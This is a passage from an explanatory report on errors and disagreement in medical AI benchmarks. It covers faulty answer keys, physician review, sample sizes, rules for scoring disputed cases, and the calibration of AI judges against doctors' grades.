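The bottom row favours the second copy because the same AI process produced both its training answers and the test answers. The top row is a fairer comparison, but it uses the cases where the two sets of answers differ most, so it exaggerates the effect on a typical case.

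Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' cases before this training, so training on the faulty answers still helped, though some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the copy with better training answers led by only about one percentage point. The other copy seems to have learned this benchmark's particular mistakes with little wider harm. A larger model might respond differently.

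### Exam questions with missing parts

Exam questions can lose essential parts when they are copied into a dataset, although they should have fewer wrong answers because exam boards write the keys. For Medmarks, a practising physician reviewed samples from four question sets, and Warner and colleagues published some of the faulty questions.

One MedQA question describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, a fast and irregular pulse and low blood pressure. The task is to choose the best next step. The text includes the words "an ECG is shown", but the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is missing from the dataset. A model might still pick the keyed answer because the pulse and blood pressure narrow the options, but it would be getting the point for a good guess. A question in MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams, is about the right blade angle for cleaning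 below the gum line. Its four options read only "A", "B", "C" and "D", so a model that hasn't memorised the key has a one-in-four chance of being right.

The physician also objected to questions that were complete. One, from the CareQA set, is about treating a diabetic patient with a large infected swelling near the anus. The keyed answer is surgery to drain it, and the physician commented that the patient should also get antibiotics. Warner and colleagues give examples from one physician's review but no error rate.

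Google had organised a larger review of MedQA two years earlier for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). Eighteen primary care physicians in the United States looked for questions with missing information, wrong answer keys or more than one reasonable reading. They first judged whether a question lacked information and whether having it would change their answer. They saw the official answer only afterwards, so it could not sway their first judgment. The team combined the physicians' ratings by majority and by unanimous vote, and recalculated the AI's accuracy without the faulty questions.

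### Review before publication

Doctors extensively reviewed two benchmarks from 2026 before their release. Both test whether a model can find medical mistakes, and both contain mistakes that their creators inserted on purpose.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can spot the faulty steps in a chain of medical reasoning. In one example, the reasoning relies on an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Language models wrote the faulty chains, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidate items. A second physician checked the first's work in 98.6% of the review records.

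For 1,000 of the candidates, another physician also marked the steps independently, without seeing the earlier marks. The two sets of marks agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so the physicians judged roughly half the steps faulty, and the kappa doesn't have the problem that arises when one answer is rare. The agreement also gives a rough idea of the physicians' error rate. If they made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong on about 8% of steps, because

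$$2\times0.083\times(1-0.083)\approx0.153.$$

If they tended to make the same mistakes, the rate was higher.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. Some of those corrections were probably careless. But the rule also removes items where a doctor caught an error that the models missed, which are among the most useful for testing AI models. The remaining items are cleaner and probably easier, as with panels that leave out doubtful patients.

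The review did improve the data for training. Training on the physician-reviewed version raised the share of faulty steps a model found by 6.55 percentage points and cut its false alarms on sound reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%. Because the test items went through the same review, part of that gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' habits.

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find and correct a mistake in a clinical note in English, Chinese or Arabic. Language researchers checked the notes first, and then two clinicians independently reviewed every item. If either clinician found a medical problem, the team revised the item. The clinicians found wrong labels in 7.5% of the English test items and medical or other problems in about 12% of the Arabic ones. In the Chinese set, one clinician found problems in 5% of items and the other in 6.5%.

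Most of the English errors were mild. About 60% of them confused two categories of mistake, "management" and "treatment", which doesn't affect whether the note contains a mistake. The Arabic problems were more serious and included outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections.

Ma and colleagues report that the clinicians never proposed conflicting corrections, but the clinicians may not have noticed the same problems. They flagged 5% and 6.5% of items, so their percent agreement must lie between 88.5% and 98.5%. Kappa could range from about −0.06, if they never flagged the same item, to 0.86, if one clinician flagged every item the other did.

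The overlap would also help to estimate how many problems both clinicians missed. Suppose one clinician flags 10 of 200 notes and the other flags 13. If they flagged nine of the same notes, they found 14 faulty notes between them, and the estimated total is 10 × 13 ÷ 9, or about 14. If they shared only three, they found 20, but the estimated total is about 43. The estimate is usually too low because it assumes that the clinicians spot problems independently, when they tend to notice the same ones.

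Both benchmarks took many of their items from older question sets, including MedQA. The supposedly correct version of an item is based on the old answer key, so a wrong answer in that key carries over into the new benchmark unless a reviewer notices it.

### How many items should doctors check?

Few teams can afford to have doctors review every item, so they check a sample. Suppose doctors check $n$ random items and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

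$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Random items checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even if reviewers found no errors in 50 items, a test the size of MedCalc-Bench could still contain about 60 wrong answers. That is enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

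The rule also assumes that the doctors spot every error in the items they check. If they notice only 70% of errors, the limit for 50 items rises from 5.8% to about 8.3%.

Usually the doctors do find some errors. Five in 100 random items suggest an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With 15 errors in 300 items, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. To estimate a rate near $p$ to within a margin $d$, a team needs about

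$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

items. Measuring an error rate of around 27% to within three percentage points would take some 840 items, which is most of MedCalc-Bench's test set. A team that only wants to know whether a benchmark has a serious problem needs far fewer. If 27% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of just 20 will almost certainly include at least one of them.

All these calculations need a random sample. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the physicians' answers didn't match the original in 40 of 50 cases, but the team had picked those cases for their large disagreements, so the 80% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 50 cases also can't be used to estimate how many of the 761 answers that the second phase did not flag are wrong.

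Combining the two groups gives a rough estimate of the test's error rate. If 80% of the 286 flagged answers are wrong, the test has at least 229 wrong answers, or 22% of the total. The 80% may be too high for flagged answers with smaller disagreements. But the 761 unflagged answers include 160 for which the AI's attempts never settled on an answer, and if half of those are also wrong, the overall rate is about 30%. Ye and colleagues overlook these 160 in one of their estimates, which assumes that all 761 original answers lie within 5% of a recomputed one. An earlier clinician review, which they cite, recommended removing only 10.3% of the test items.

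The physicians could narrow this range by randomly sampling each group and weighting the results by group size, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example. The groups would be the flagged answers, the unsettled ones and the 601 where the original and recomputed answers agree. Even 100 items from the last group would be useful.

### Correcting a benchmark after publication

MedCalc-Bench's creators began releasing revised versions in November 2025. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations. They ran two older Claude models on both versions and compared the results with the figures that Anthropic had published in January 2026:

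| | Original version | Version 1.2 | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 65.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 80.5% | 54.4% |

Sonnet's score rose by 18 points without any change to the model. Comparing its 80.5% with another model's score on the original version would greatly overstate the difference between them. Anthropic did not state which version it used. Its figures are closer to those for the original, but its Sonnet figure is still eight points lower, so the wording of the question or the method of reading the answers probably affected the score too.

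Old scores can't be converted by adding a fixed number of points, because Haiku gained 15 points and Sonnet gained 18. If the creators corrected only the reference answer, researchers can rescore the saved responses. If the creators replaced the question, researchers have to run the old models again, and a company may have withdrawn them by then.

Ye and colleagues recommend changing the reference answer to "unknown" for impossible questions, which is less straightforward. This keeps the question and gives a model credit for answering that information is missing. But the original instructions required a number, so a model that followed them would now lose the point. The instructions therefore have to change too, and responses to the old instructions are no longer a fair basis for comparison.

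The way people find errors can also bias the corrected version of a benchmark. Users are most likely to report a wrong answer when a strong model's answer differs from it. If the creators fix only the reported items, they are in effect doing a discrepant review, with the same bias in the models' favour.

Creators can avoid much of the confusion by numbering each release, keeping old ones available and listing every item they changed and why. Ye and colleagues say the release notes for MedCalc-Bench are too general for this. Creators could also run a few models on both versions to show how far the scores moved, and report results separately for unchanged items to allow a direct comparison with older models. Researchers who publish a score should name the version they used, since the number of questions may otherwise be the only clue. The original MedCalc-Bench has 1,047 test items, while version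 1.2 and the set that Warner and colleagues used for Medmarks each have 1,100.

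## How should an answer be scored when doctors disagree?

Most of the faulty answers in MedCalc-Bench had a single correct replacement. Other reference answers are harder to correct because competent doctors disagree about the case. They disagree for three main reasons, and further review helps with some more than others.

### Why doctors disagree

A doctor may make a mistake. If a reviewer overlooks the heart-strain marker in the breathless woman's file and writes "pneumonia", another reviewer will probably notice the marker, and a short discussion will settle the matter. Adding reviewers helps catch such mistakes, as long as they don't all overlook the same thing.

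Doctors may also disagree because the file lacks a fact they need. Nobody recorded that the woman slept on three pillows, so each reader has to guess how she slept. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because they would have to guess too. Somebody has to ask the patient or, if it's too late for that, rewrite the question so that the answer doesn't depend on the missing fact.

Finally, the evidence may support several answers even when the file is complete and everyone has read it carefully. Adding reviewers then gives a more precise measure of the split but doesn't remove it. Suppose 60% of all specialists would diagnose heart failure from a certain file and 40% wouldn't. A panel of 101 would have a majority for heart failure about 98% of the time, so the dataset would almost always record heart failure as the answer despite the 40% who disagree.

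The votes alone don't show which of these causes led to a disagreement. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) reviewed some of the most disputed skin images in a dataset with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal and its counts weren't published, but it suggests that adding reviewers would have done little to resolve the disagreement over those images.

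### Pathologists and the same slide

Pathology is well suited to measuring disagreement because every doctor can look at the same tissue. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a set of 240 biopsies, giving 6,900 diagnoses. Three internationally known specialists set the reference answers by judging every slide independently and then discussing those they disagreed on.

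The four possible diagnoses, from least to most serious, were harmless tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which cancer-like cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Agreement among the 115 pathologists' readings | Agreement among the three specialists' first readings |
|---|---|---|
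| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 75.3% | 90.3% |

Both columns measure agreement with the final reference answer, which inflates the specialists' scores because they set that answer. Before their discussion, all three agreed on only 180 of the 240 slides.

On one slide, 13 of 27 pathologists agreed with the panel's diagnosis of atypia, nine called the tissue benign and five diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). The difference matters to the patient because a DCIS diagnosis can lead to surgery, radiotherapy or hormone treatment.

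Halasey reports in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* that many pathologists were angry because the study seemed to suggest an error rate of nearly 25%. They had good reason to object to that reading. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, so agreement in daily practice should be higher. The participants also had only one slide per patient and couldn't order extra stains or ask a colleague. Elmore and colleagues also state that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do.

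The panel's judgments don't seem to have been unusual, though. In 17 cases, the specialists had initially disagreed and their final answer differed from the participants' most common one, but using the participants' answer for those cases hardly changed the results. A more likely explanation for the disagreement is that breast tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, while the categories have sharp boundaries.

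How cases are chosen greatly affects such figures. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of how often pathologists mistook benign tissue for DCIS. The rate was at most 3.2% in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, but as high as 34% in studies of cases picked for a second opinion.

El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) later tested whether discussion can settle the hardest cases. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, they asked 13 breast specialists from the UK and Ireland whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. Agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2% after two meetings. Not all the specialists took part in the second vote, so the totals below differ.

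| Biopsy | Atypia–no atypia, before the meetings | After the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| Case 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| Case 4 | 7–6 | 3–6 |
| Case 10 | 7–6 | 5–4 |

In case 5, discussion seems to have cleared up a mistake or a misunderstanding. In case 7, a clear majority for one answer became a clear majority for the opposite answer, so the reference answer would depend on when the specialists voted. Case 10 stayed almost evenly split. The specialists also disagreed about what the signs meant. Some took a loss of the cells' normal orientation as evidence of atypia, while others took it as evidence against atypia.

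Follow-up didn't resolve these cases either. All ten women had benign tissue at the next procedure and a normal mammogram at the first yearly check. These results are reassuring about cancer, but they can't show whether the original sample contained atypia.

### Disagreement in HealthBench

Doctors also disagree about whether an AI system's reply is good. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. For a sample of the replies, physicians also marked whether each reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Each item was a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria, usually marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

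The analysis divides the variance of the marks (how much they differ across the dataset) into three parts. Physician identity explained 2.4%, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Leaving out the marks of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case.

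The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between good and bad replies, on which both physicians agreed, because the statistical model had no separate term for the item. It is therefore not the share of disagreement caused by hard cases. A rough calculation separates the two parts. The marks have a total variance of 0.18. If two physicians disagree on 22% of items, the variance within items is half of that, 0.11, or about 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for generally strict or lenient physicians leaves roughly 58 of the 81.8 percentage points that come from two physicians marking the same item differently. The other 23 or so come from differences between items.

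The cause of those 58 points is unknown. They may reflect physicians' settled opinions about particular replies, or careless marking. To tell these apart, the same physician would have to mark the same item twice, and none did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same slides of atypia twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI replies are similarly inconsistent, much of the 58 points is due to chance.

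One cause of disagreement did stand out. Physicians had separately tagged some conversations as ambiguously worded or lacking context, and others as raising a medical question with no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Items | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

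The odds that doctors disagreed were 2.55 times as high for conversations with missing context or unclear wording as for conversations without uncertainty. Genuine ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, plausible range 0.82 to 1.25).

This need not contradict the results from pathology, because the tasks differ. The pathologists had to choose one diagnosis for borderline tissue. Two physicians using a rubric can agree that a medical question has no settled answer and that the reply should have said so.

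Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could be larger than that suggests. If missing context caused the whole difference, supplying it would cut disagreement on these items from about 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third.

#### Do the rubrics reward style?

Two physicians can agree that a reply meets a criterion that should never have been in the rubric. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a public dispute in 2026 that was partly about this problem. A paper in *Nature Medicine* had found that general AI models beat specialist medical tools, including OpenEvidence, on popular benchmarks. The company behind OpenEvidence replied that HealthBench scores answers "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices", and gave the example of an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email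 header.

A single example can't show that style largely determines the scores, and the company had an obvious interest in the argument. It had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. But the journal's peer reviewers raised a related concern that the people who design benchmarks, set the scoring norms and optimise the models have too much in common. The published paper includes a third test, added in response.

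The variance analysis can't settle the dispute because it measures how consistently physicians applied the criteria, not whether the criteria were worth applying. In that analysis, three AI models classified about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgment by majority vote, though the models' individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more value-judgment language. A better check would be to ask physicians who didn't write the rubrics which criteria would matter to a patient, then rescore the systems using only those.

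### Ten doctors and three answers

Suppose ten doctors read the breathless woman's file. Six diagnose heart failure, three pneumonia and one a clot in the lung. The table shows how much credit each answer would get under four rules. It also compares two invented AI systems on ten patients, each of whom divides the doctors in the same way. System A diagnoses heart failure in six of the patients and a clot in four. System B diagnoses heart failure in five and pneumonia in five.

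| Scoring rule | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Clot | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| Credit in proportion to votes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40% | 45% |
| Any answer with at least 20% of votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Exclude the case | – | – | – | – | – |

System A wins under the majority rule and loses under the next two, although neither system has changed a single answer.

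Majority scoring is simple, and it's reasonable when the minority has made a mistake. Otherwise, it scores pneumonia, which three in ten doctors considered the best answer, the same as a diagnosis none of them chose. It also makes the reference answer depend on who was on the panel. If three doctors were chosen at random from a large group with the same 6–3–1 split, a majority would choose heart failure 65% of the time, pneumonia 22% and a clot 3%, and all three would disagree 11% of the time.

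Proportional credit preserves the split. However, the best possible score on this case is 0.6, so a perfect system can't reach 100% unless researchers divide by the highest score available. The rule also doesn't reward a system for admitting doubt, because always naming the most popular diagnosis earns the most points. To reward honest doubt, researchers can ask for a probability for each diagnosis, $q_i$, and compare it with the share of doctors who chose it, $v_i$. The penalty is

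$$\sum_i (q_i-v_i)^2 .$$

A system that gives 60%, 30% and 10% has a penalty of 0. One that is certain of heart failure gets 0.26, and one that is certain of a clot gets 1.26. The penalty still measures agreement with doctors, so it would penalise a system that was certain and correct.

Accepting more than one answer makes sense when several are defensible, but someone has to choose the cut-off. With a limit of 10% instead of 20%, the clot would also count as correct. Accepting too many answers can make a test too easy to be useful, as in the Polish study, where nearly all of Doctorina's diagnoses passed.

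None of the rules is best for every split, so the most useful thing a dataset can include is a record of how the doctors voted. Anyone can then apply a different rule and see whether the ranking changes. If the doctors split because a fact was missing, a system that asks for that fact should also get credit, but none of the four rules gives it any.

### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Excluding disputed cases is tempting because it leaves only answers that nobody disputes. Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study of clots in the lung. Three senior radiologists set the reference answers for scans from three hospitals in Xinjiang, China. The team removed scans without a confident consensus, to avoid "uncertainty-related bias", and analysed the remaining 600.

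The figures for each hospital imply that the AI system was right on 485 of the 600 scans, or 81%. This conflicts with the count of 43 errors elsewhere in the paper, which would make it 93%. The paper doesn't report how many equivocal scans the team removed, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on all the patients. If the team removed 60, and the system would have matched the radiologists' best guess on half of them, its accuracy would fall from 81% to 78%. If the team removed 150, and the system again matched on half, it would fall to 75%.

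The choice of which scans to discuss may have helped the AI further. The radiologists discussed a scan if they disagreed with one another or if the AI disagreed with them, and the discussion could lead to the scan's removal. Scans on which everyone agreed stayed in. The radiologists' kappa of 0.88 is also less impressive if, as seems likely, it covers only the scans that remained.

Tudi and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to well-defined cases. Measuring performance on those cases is legitimate, but a hospital that buys the software also has to handle equivocal scans. At the least, a study should report how many cases it excluded and what the system answered on them.

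Exclusion can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases whose images three dermatologists had all judged good enough to assess. To compare each dermatologist with the others, the team had to reconstruct who had given which diagnosis, and this left 78 cases. The dermatologists had given more diagnoses per case and been less confident on those 78 than on the 240 excluded. The team had not set out to choose hard cases, but a score on the 78 probably understates how well the models would do on all 318.

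### When an expert scores like a coin toss

Keeping doubtful cases also has a drawback. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that such cases can hide the difference between an expert and someone who is guessing.

One argument starts with a yes-or-no question whose reference answer is the majority opinion of a panel of doctors. If three of five doctors said yes, a sixth doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of saying yes. On a test made up of such questions, that doctor's expected score is about 60%, regardless of skill, while a coin toss would score 50%. If nine in ten doctors agree on every question, the doctor's expected score rises to about 90% and the coin's stays at 50%.

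High scores on disputed questions are therefore extremely unlikely. With 100 questions and 60% agreement, a doctor has about a one in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 of the reference answers. With 90% agreement, the chance is 99%.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference answers, and three others read the same images. The results below cover one of the simpler tasks, spotting devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The AI models are no longer current.

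| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

Gemini 3 was only five points behind the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays, but 26 points behind on those where all five had agreed. A test with mostly disputed images would have made the model look nearly as good as the radiologists.

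The result for enlarged hearts is more striking but less certain. On a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68 over all the X-rays. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. Only six of these showed an enlarged heart, so one or two images could change the gap a great deal.

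The paper recommends reporting results separately for each level of agreement among doctors, which requires several opinions per case. It also warns against treating an adjudicated answer as certain. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, only two of the three support the reference answer, and a different third doctor might have reversed it.

This argument applies only when the reference answer is a majority opinion. A biopsy or a later event can show that the majority was wrong. Disputed cases can still measure skill, but inefficiently. Reliably distinguishing a 60% scorer from a coin toss takes roughly 400 cases, compared with fewer than 20 for a 90% scorer. Unanimous cases also tend to be easy, so a system that does well on them hasn't shown that it can help with the patients about whom doctors most want a second opinion.

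An AI system can also outscore individual doctors on disputed cases without knowing more medicine. In the 6–3–1 example, a randomly chosen doctor matches the majority 60% of the time, while a system that has learned which diagnosis doctors most often choose would match it every time.

### Scoring against a range of possible answers

Stutz and colleagues keep the disputed cases and make the score reflect uncertainty about the diagnosis. They used a dataset in which several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses for a patient's skin photographs, choosing from 419 conditions. The usual method combines these rankings with the same $1/r$ points that broke the three doctors' tie over the breathless woman, then treats the top diagnosis as the only right answer.

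An alternative method generates many combined rankings of the possible diagnoses, each reasonably consistent with the dermatologists' lists. It scores the AI system against the top diagnosis in each ranking and averages the results. Researchers have to decide how much to trust the dermatologists, and the less they trust them, the more the rankings vary. If they trust them completely, all the rankings are the same and the method gives the ordinary score.

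For example, six dermatologists examined one lesion. Four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Haemangioma usually ranked higher, so it comes first by about 3.5 points to 3.3 if tied diagnoses share the same place. One AI model included haemangioma in its three suggestions but left out melanoma, while another included both. Ordinary scoring marks both models as right. Under the new method, the model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical model used to combine the lists, and the other scored 1 or 0.99.

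The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. Ordinary scoring usually overstated the models' accuracy. A model's accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the reference answers. When Stutz and colleagues required a model's top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists', scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

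The method's weak point is that nobody knows how to set the level of trust correctly, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of levels. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the dermatologists made, and neither can latent class analysis. Elangovan and colleagues caution that scoring against a spread of opinions doesn't restore the lost contrast between experts and guessers, so it is still useful to report results for clear and disputed cases separately.

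### Dangerous minority answers

Giving credit for minority opinions could reward bad medicine. Suppose one doctor in ten would have sent the breathless woman home with cough syrup. Proportional scoring would then give an AI system a tenth of a point for the same advice, even though it could kill her. Over a large test, a system could collect a fair number of points this way.

Potential harm needs its own score because votes only measure how many doctors hold an opinion. A panel can mark some answers as unsafe, so that they earn nothing or lose points however many doctors chose them. HealthBench's rubrics already allow negative points, and the Johannesburg study scored patient safety separately from the diagnosis. Reviewers can also ask a doctor who disagrees with all the others to explain. If the doctor overlooked a blood marker, for example, the vote was a mistake and shouldn't earn any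 answer credit.

Majority scoring has the same problem, because the minority answer is sometimes the one that is dangerous to miss. For the disputed skin lesion, this method gave full marks to the model that never mentioned melanoma.

Scoring answers by risk level still leaves disputed cases. Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk. This made the reference answers more certain on average, but the dermatologists' lists for many patients still supported more than one risk level. A cautious rule would count a case as high risk whenever a fair share of doctors did. Under that rule, a system could score very well by calling every mole a melanoma, so the test would also have to count unnecessary biopsies.

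Scoring the recommended next step instead of the diagnosis can sometimes avoid the dispute. A dermatologist who suspects a haemangioma and one who suspects melanoma may both want a biopsy, so both could give full credit to a system that recommends it. This doesn't work for the breast lesions in the British and Irish study, because the next step depends on the diagnosis. A woman with atypia has another procedure, then yearly mammograms for five years if it finds no cancer, while a woman without atypia goes back to routine screening.

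## Can AI models do part of the checking?

In tests of medical AI, a model could grade answers against doctors' reference answers, flag cases for doctors to review, or set the reference answers itself. The evidence is strongest for grading, as long as researchers first adjust the model to the doctors' scale. Flagging also looks useful, though teams rarely check the cases that a model didn't flag. There is very little evidence that a model can replace doctors in setting reference answers, except in tasks where the answer is already in a text or follows from a calculation.

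### The three-model jury in Johannesburg

The "jury" that scored the Johannesburg answers had three AI judges, all from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Rouillard and colleagues compared the jury with the panels on 330 diagnoses the panels had already graded, 300 from AI models and 30 from the wards. Each judge scored the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis, the reasoning and patient safety from 1 to 5, and the jury's score was the average of the three judges' scores.

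To see how well doctors would do the same job, the team asked a second set of panels to regrade 30 of the AI diagnoses. The table compares the AI grading and the second panels' grading with the first panels' grades. A rank correlation is 1 when two graders put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| | Jury: points below first panels | Second panels: points below first panels | Jury: rank correlation | Second panels: rank correlation |
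|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury was stricter than either set of doctors, but its ranking of the answers was closer to the first panels' ranking than the second panels' was. The jury and the first panels also agreed on which AI model was better in about 89% of pairs drawn from eight of the models that had produced the diagnoses.

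The jury missed 4.2% of the dangerous answers, while the second panels missed 16.7%. Rouillard and colleagues counted a grader as missing a dangerous answer if the first panel had scored its safety at 1 or 2 and the grader scored it at least three points higher.

Those percentages correspond to 4 of 95 answers for the jury and 2 of 12 for the second panels. With only 12 answers, the second panels' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Rouillard and colleagues put the probability that the jury's rate is lower at 96%, but their calculation assumes beforehand that every possible rate is equally likely, which raises the second panels' estimated rate. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference is not statistically significant. On the 12 answers that both graded, the jury missed at most one.

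The jury's strictness also improves its result here, because a judge that scores safety almost a point lower than the panels will rarely score an answer three points higher. A judge that gave every answer a 1 would miss no unsafe answers, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish them from safe ones.

The second panels received the same material as the jury, without the case records, whereas the first panels had just studied the whole file. This makes the comparison between the jury and the second panels fair, but it doesn't show how closely two fully informed panels would agree. In one case, the first panel judged a stroke answer risky partly because the patient was young, but the jury didn't know the patient's age. The first panels also made mistakes. One marked an answer down for leaving out tuberculosis when the answer had included it.

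### Putting the jury on the doctors' scale

The team corrected the jury's strictness with a method called isotonic regression. It replaces each of a judge's scores, $x$, with a new value, $f(x)$, chosen to be as close as possible to the panels' scores, $y$, without ever reversing the judge's order:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(1)\le f(2)\le f(3)\le f(4)\le f(5).$$

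Suppose the answers that a judge scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 received average panel scores of 2.0, 3.2, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.6, respectively. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. If the judge gave both scores equally often, a 2 and a 3 would each become 3.1. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 would become 2.0, 4.1 and 4.6.

Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each judge and each of the four measures. They tested the curves by fitting them on four fifths of the diagnoses and applying them to the rest. The average gap between the jury and the panels disappeared. The typical error on a single answer fell from 1.4 to 1.0 points for the diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety, on a scale of only five points. The calibrated jury is therefore suited to comparing systems over hundreds of cases, but not to deciding whether one answer was safe.

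Calibration also pulls extreme scores towards the middle. In the invented example, no answer can score below 2.0 after calibration, however low the judge's original score. This probably helps explain why so few answers in Johannesburg fell below the danger line after calibration. The 4.2% miss rate comes from the scores before calibration and could well be higher afterwards.

### Judges that disagree with one another

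*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Most of the scores came from earlier studies, including the Boston emergency study.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians. For the first two tasks, agreement means their scores differed by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the others, it means their scores differed by at most 10% of the maximum score.

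| Task | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published journal cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnosing Boston emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Explaining a diagnosis, out of 19 points | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Managing a patient | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Writing a consultation note | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |

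None of the three large commercial models matched the physicians on every task. They also disagreed with one another, in no consistent direction. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the journal cases, averaging 71% of the available points against the physicians' 88%, but the highest on the emergency patients, so one fixed adjustment could not correct its scores.

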